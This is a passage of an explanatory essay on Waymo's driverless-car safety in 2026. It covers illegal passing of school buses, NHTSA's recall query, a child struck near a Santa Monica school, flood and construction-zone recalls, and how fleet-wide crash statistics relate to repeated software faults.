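A wrong "Yes" only makes a car wait, but a wrong "No" sends it past a bus with children around it. Waymo could therefore keep a car stopped on one person's "Yes" but require a "No" from two people before it moves. If assistants wrongly said "No" once in 200 times and made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong only once in 40,000. But their mistakes wouldn't be independent if they were looking at the same poor picture, so the real improvement would be smaller.

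The episode also complicates the comparison with human drivers. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were other passenger vehicles, and the Waymo car was the only one the NTSB describes as stopping first.

### The regulator's query and Waymo's reply

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall fixed the defect, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes NHTSA's statement that "a majority" of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said every affected car had the fix. NHTSA will also examine what caused the later incidents.

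Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). This reply and the statement it answers can both be true, and neither establishes whether the fix worked.

NHTSA's statement is about a share of incidents, and the two periods have very different lengths. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the following year contained roughly 36 school weeks. If there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks and 30 in the 36, then 60 per cent came after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.8. The rate per mile would have fallen further if the cars were driving more. The public filing doesn't give the number of incidents, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rates.

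Waymo's figure counts citations, which require someone to catch the violation. Austin has cameras on its buses, but reports from Atlanta have depended on bystanders, according to Koopman. The period since March also includes the summer holidays. Still, the fleet received 12 citations in seven weeks and then none for about eight months, so it has probably improved, unless enforcement changed at the same time.

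Even on that favourable reading, the January incident shows that at least one failure after November had a different cause from the one in the recall report. Completely fixing a known cause does not ensure that the cars will reliably stay stopped for a school bus.

### Children, floods and closed roads

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV during drop-off time. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

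NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed "appropriate caution", which goes beyond obeying the speed limit. A careful driver who saw that street would expect a child to appear and would slow down before one did. Slowing down early makes a large difference because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph but only about 3 metres from 15 mph, not counting reaction time. People tend to leave requirements like "drive more slowly when a hidden child is likely" unwritten, but a program can check this one only after someone decides how likely a child must be and how slowly the car must then go. NHTSA hasn't yet reached a finding, so it isn't clear whether Waymo's software lacked such a rule or had one that no car could have followed well enough in this case.

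Two other recalls in 2026 raise the same question away from schools. In May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,791 driving systems because a car might slow for standing water on a higher-speed road and then drive into it. In June, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) covered 3,871 systems that might enter a closed construction zone and keep driving at speed. Neither notice states whether Waymo left out the requirement, wrote it badly or trained the car in a simulator without realistic floods and closures.

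Waymo had no permanent remedy ready in either case, so it restricted where and when the cars could drive. It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps because of the floods, and it restricted freeway driving because of the construction zones. It also planned a software update to detect construction zones and keep the cars out of them.

### A good average and a repeated mistake

Waymo's own analysis of 271 million driverless miles found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The difference was 841 crashes, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers and about 185 for Waymo's cars. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, notes that the advantage was even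 larger for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists.

Independent work also finds that driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, which is useful because a company's analysis of its own safety deserves some suspicion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety* (2026) describes a study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint Real*, cautions that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than ordinary crash data. That is a reason to doubt the exact percentage, but only a very large error would remove a gap of this size.

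The school-bus violations hardly affect these statistics, because none of those described in the recall report led to a collision. Even a much worse failure would have changed the figures little. Suppose that Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles, illegally passed every one, and injured someone once in every 10,000 passes. Over 271 million miles, they would pass about 54,000 buses and injure someone five or six times. The total would rise from 185 to about 190, and Waymo could still report a reduction of just over 81 per cent.

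Koopman's back-of-the-envelope estimate is that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying the law around school buses. Waymo maintained that its cars did better than people. Even if Koopman is right, his estimate doesn't contradict the crash statistics, because a driver that is five times safer over a year can still be ten times worse during the few seconds a week it spends near school buses.

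A safety average combines miles driven on different versions of the software. NHTSA notes that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025. The release that drove past school buses came out the following month. Koopman points out that safe miles on earlier software did not predict how the new software would behave around buses. Each release would need its own evidence, at least for the situations its changes could affect.

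Waymo's cars repeated the mistake because they share software. A human driver fined for illegally passing a school bus usually doesn't do it again, and Koopman cites a repeat-offence rate of only 2 per cent in Austin. Human drivers also differ in their habits, whereas a faulty software release gives thousands of cars the same fault overnight. A citation for one car doesn't correct the others until engineers find the cause and update them all. The advantage of shared software is that a successful fix reaches every car within days.

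In a comment on Koopman's post, a reader asks whether a few failures in rare situations are acceptable if there are far fewer deaths and injuries overall. Waymo's figures make this a serious argument against the Austin school district's request. They imply that its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If Waymo's cars drove 20,000 miles a week in Austin during the school run, and human drivers took over all of those trips, there would be one extra injury crash about every 16 weeks, whereas the documented violations had injured nobody.

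Waymo could have protected the children without taking every car off the road. Using safety drivers during the school run, or routes that avoided the buses, would have kept nearly all of the benefit. The cars' strong average safety record is a good reason to keep them on the road, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fault around school buses without safeguards while engineers work on it.
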